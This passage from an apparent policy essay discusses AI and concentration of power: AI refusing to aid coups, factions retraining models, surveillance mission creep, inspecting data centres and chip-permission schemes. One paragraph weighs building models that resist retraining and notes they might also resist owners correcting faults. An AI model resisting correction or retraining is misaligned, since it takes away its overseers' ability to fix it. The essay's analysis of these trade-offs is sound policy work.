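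A rule against helping anyone take power could also protect an extremist regime from its victims. If an AI refused to help people overthrow a dictator but ran his police because the law required it, it would be worse than no AI at all. To avoid this, the AI would also have to refuse to help rulers suppress peaceful opposition.

The people most likely to attempt a coup may also be able to retrain the model. Experiments on emergent misalignment found that a few thousand examples can greatly change how a model behaves. Retraining would take time and involve other people, which might give someone a chance to raise the alarm, but the delay would not stop a determined faction for long. Companies could make a model resist such retraining, but it might then also resist decent owners trying to correct a fault. A rule that the model should refuse to take part in a coup, but never deceive its owners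 or sabotage their work, would limit this danger, though it would also leave the owners free to look for another model that obeyed.

### Who watches, and who watches them

Preventing small groups from misusing AI may require a lot of surveillance. Martin warns that even surveillance that is necessary against dangerous users of AI could suffer "mission creep" and end in totalitarianism. Measures that reduce the danger from terrorists can therefore increase the danger from governments, and he doubts that any single strategy can deal with both. In one of his scenarios, an alliance of powerful groups exploits people's reasonable fear of advanced AI, sells governments surveillance systems as protection, and uses those systems to impose its own ideology on the world.

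Temporary powers often last. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set several of the new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made most of them permanent.

Watching data centres is much less intrusive than watching people. There are few very large ones, satellites can see them, and an inspector can count chips without reading anyone's messages. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AIs could eventually do some inspections, checking a company's code and reporting only whether it had kept to an agreement. But as any given ability gets cheaper, smaller groups will be able to do dangerous things with ordinary equipment, and a government that still wanted to prevent all of them would have to watch more and more people. Hendrycks and colleagues hope their measures, which they do not regard as a permanent solution, will gain time to protect essential services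 and stockpile protective equipment, so that fewer attacks succeed and people have less reason to accept constant surveillance.

Governments would also be tempted to save effort by concentrating on religious or political minorities. As with the checks on employees, nearly everyone they suspected would be innocent. The policy could also create new enemies, since Kallenborn and Ackerman expect repression to provoke further attacks. Judges could help by requiring evidence about a particular person's conduct before the police can watch them, and by setting an end date for the surveillance that officials cannot extend on their own.

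Safeguards against extremists might also create new dangers by concentrating power. If chips needed regular permission to keep working, whoever issued the permission could shut down a rival's economy. If only two or three companies were allowed to keep advanced models, a faction would have fewer places to infiltrate but would gain more power from each. Dividing authority among companies, courts and several governments would make this power harder to abuse, but it would also slow the response to an emergency.

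A system built with good intentions can still do harm if someone else inherits it. Before 1933 the political police in Prussia, Germany's largest state, kept files on communists and Nazis as threats to the republic. When the Nazis took over the Prussian government, they got the files and used the ones on communists to decide whom to arrest.
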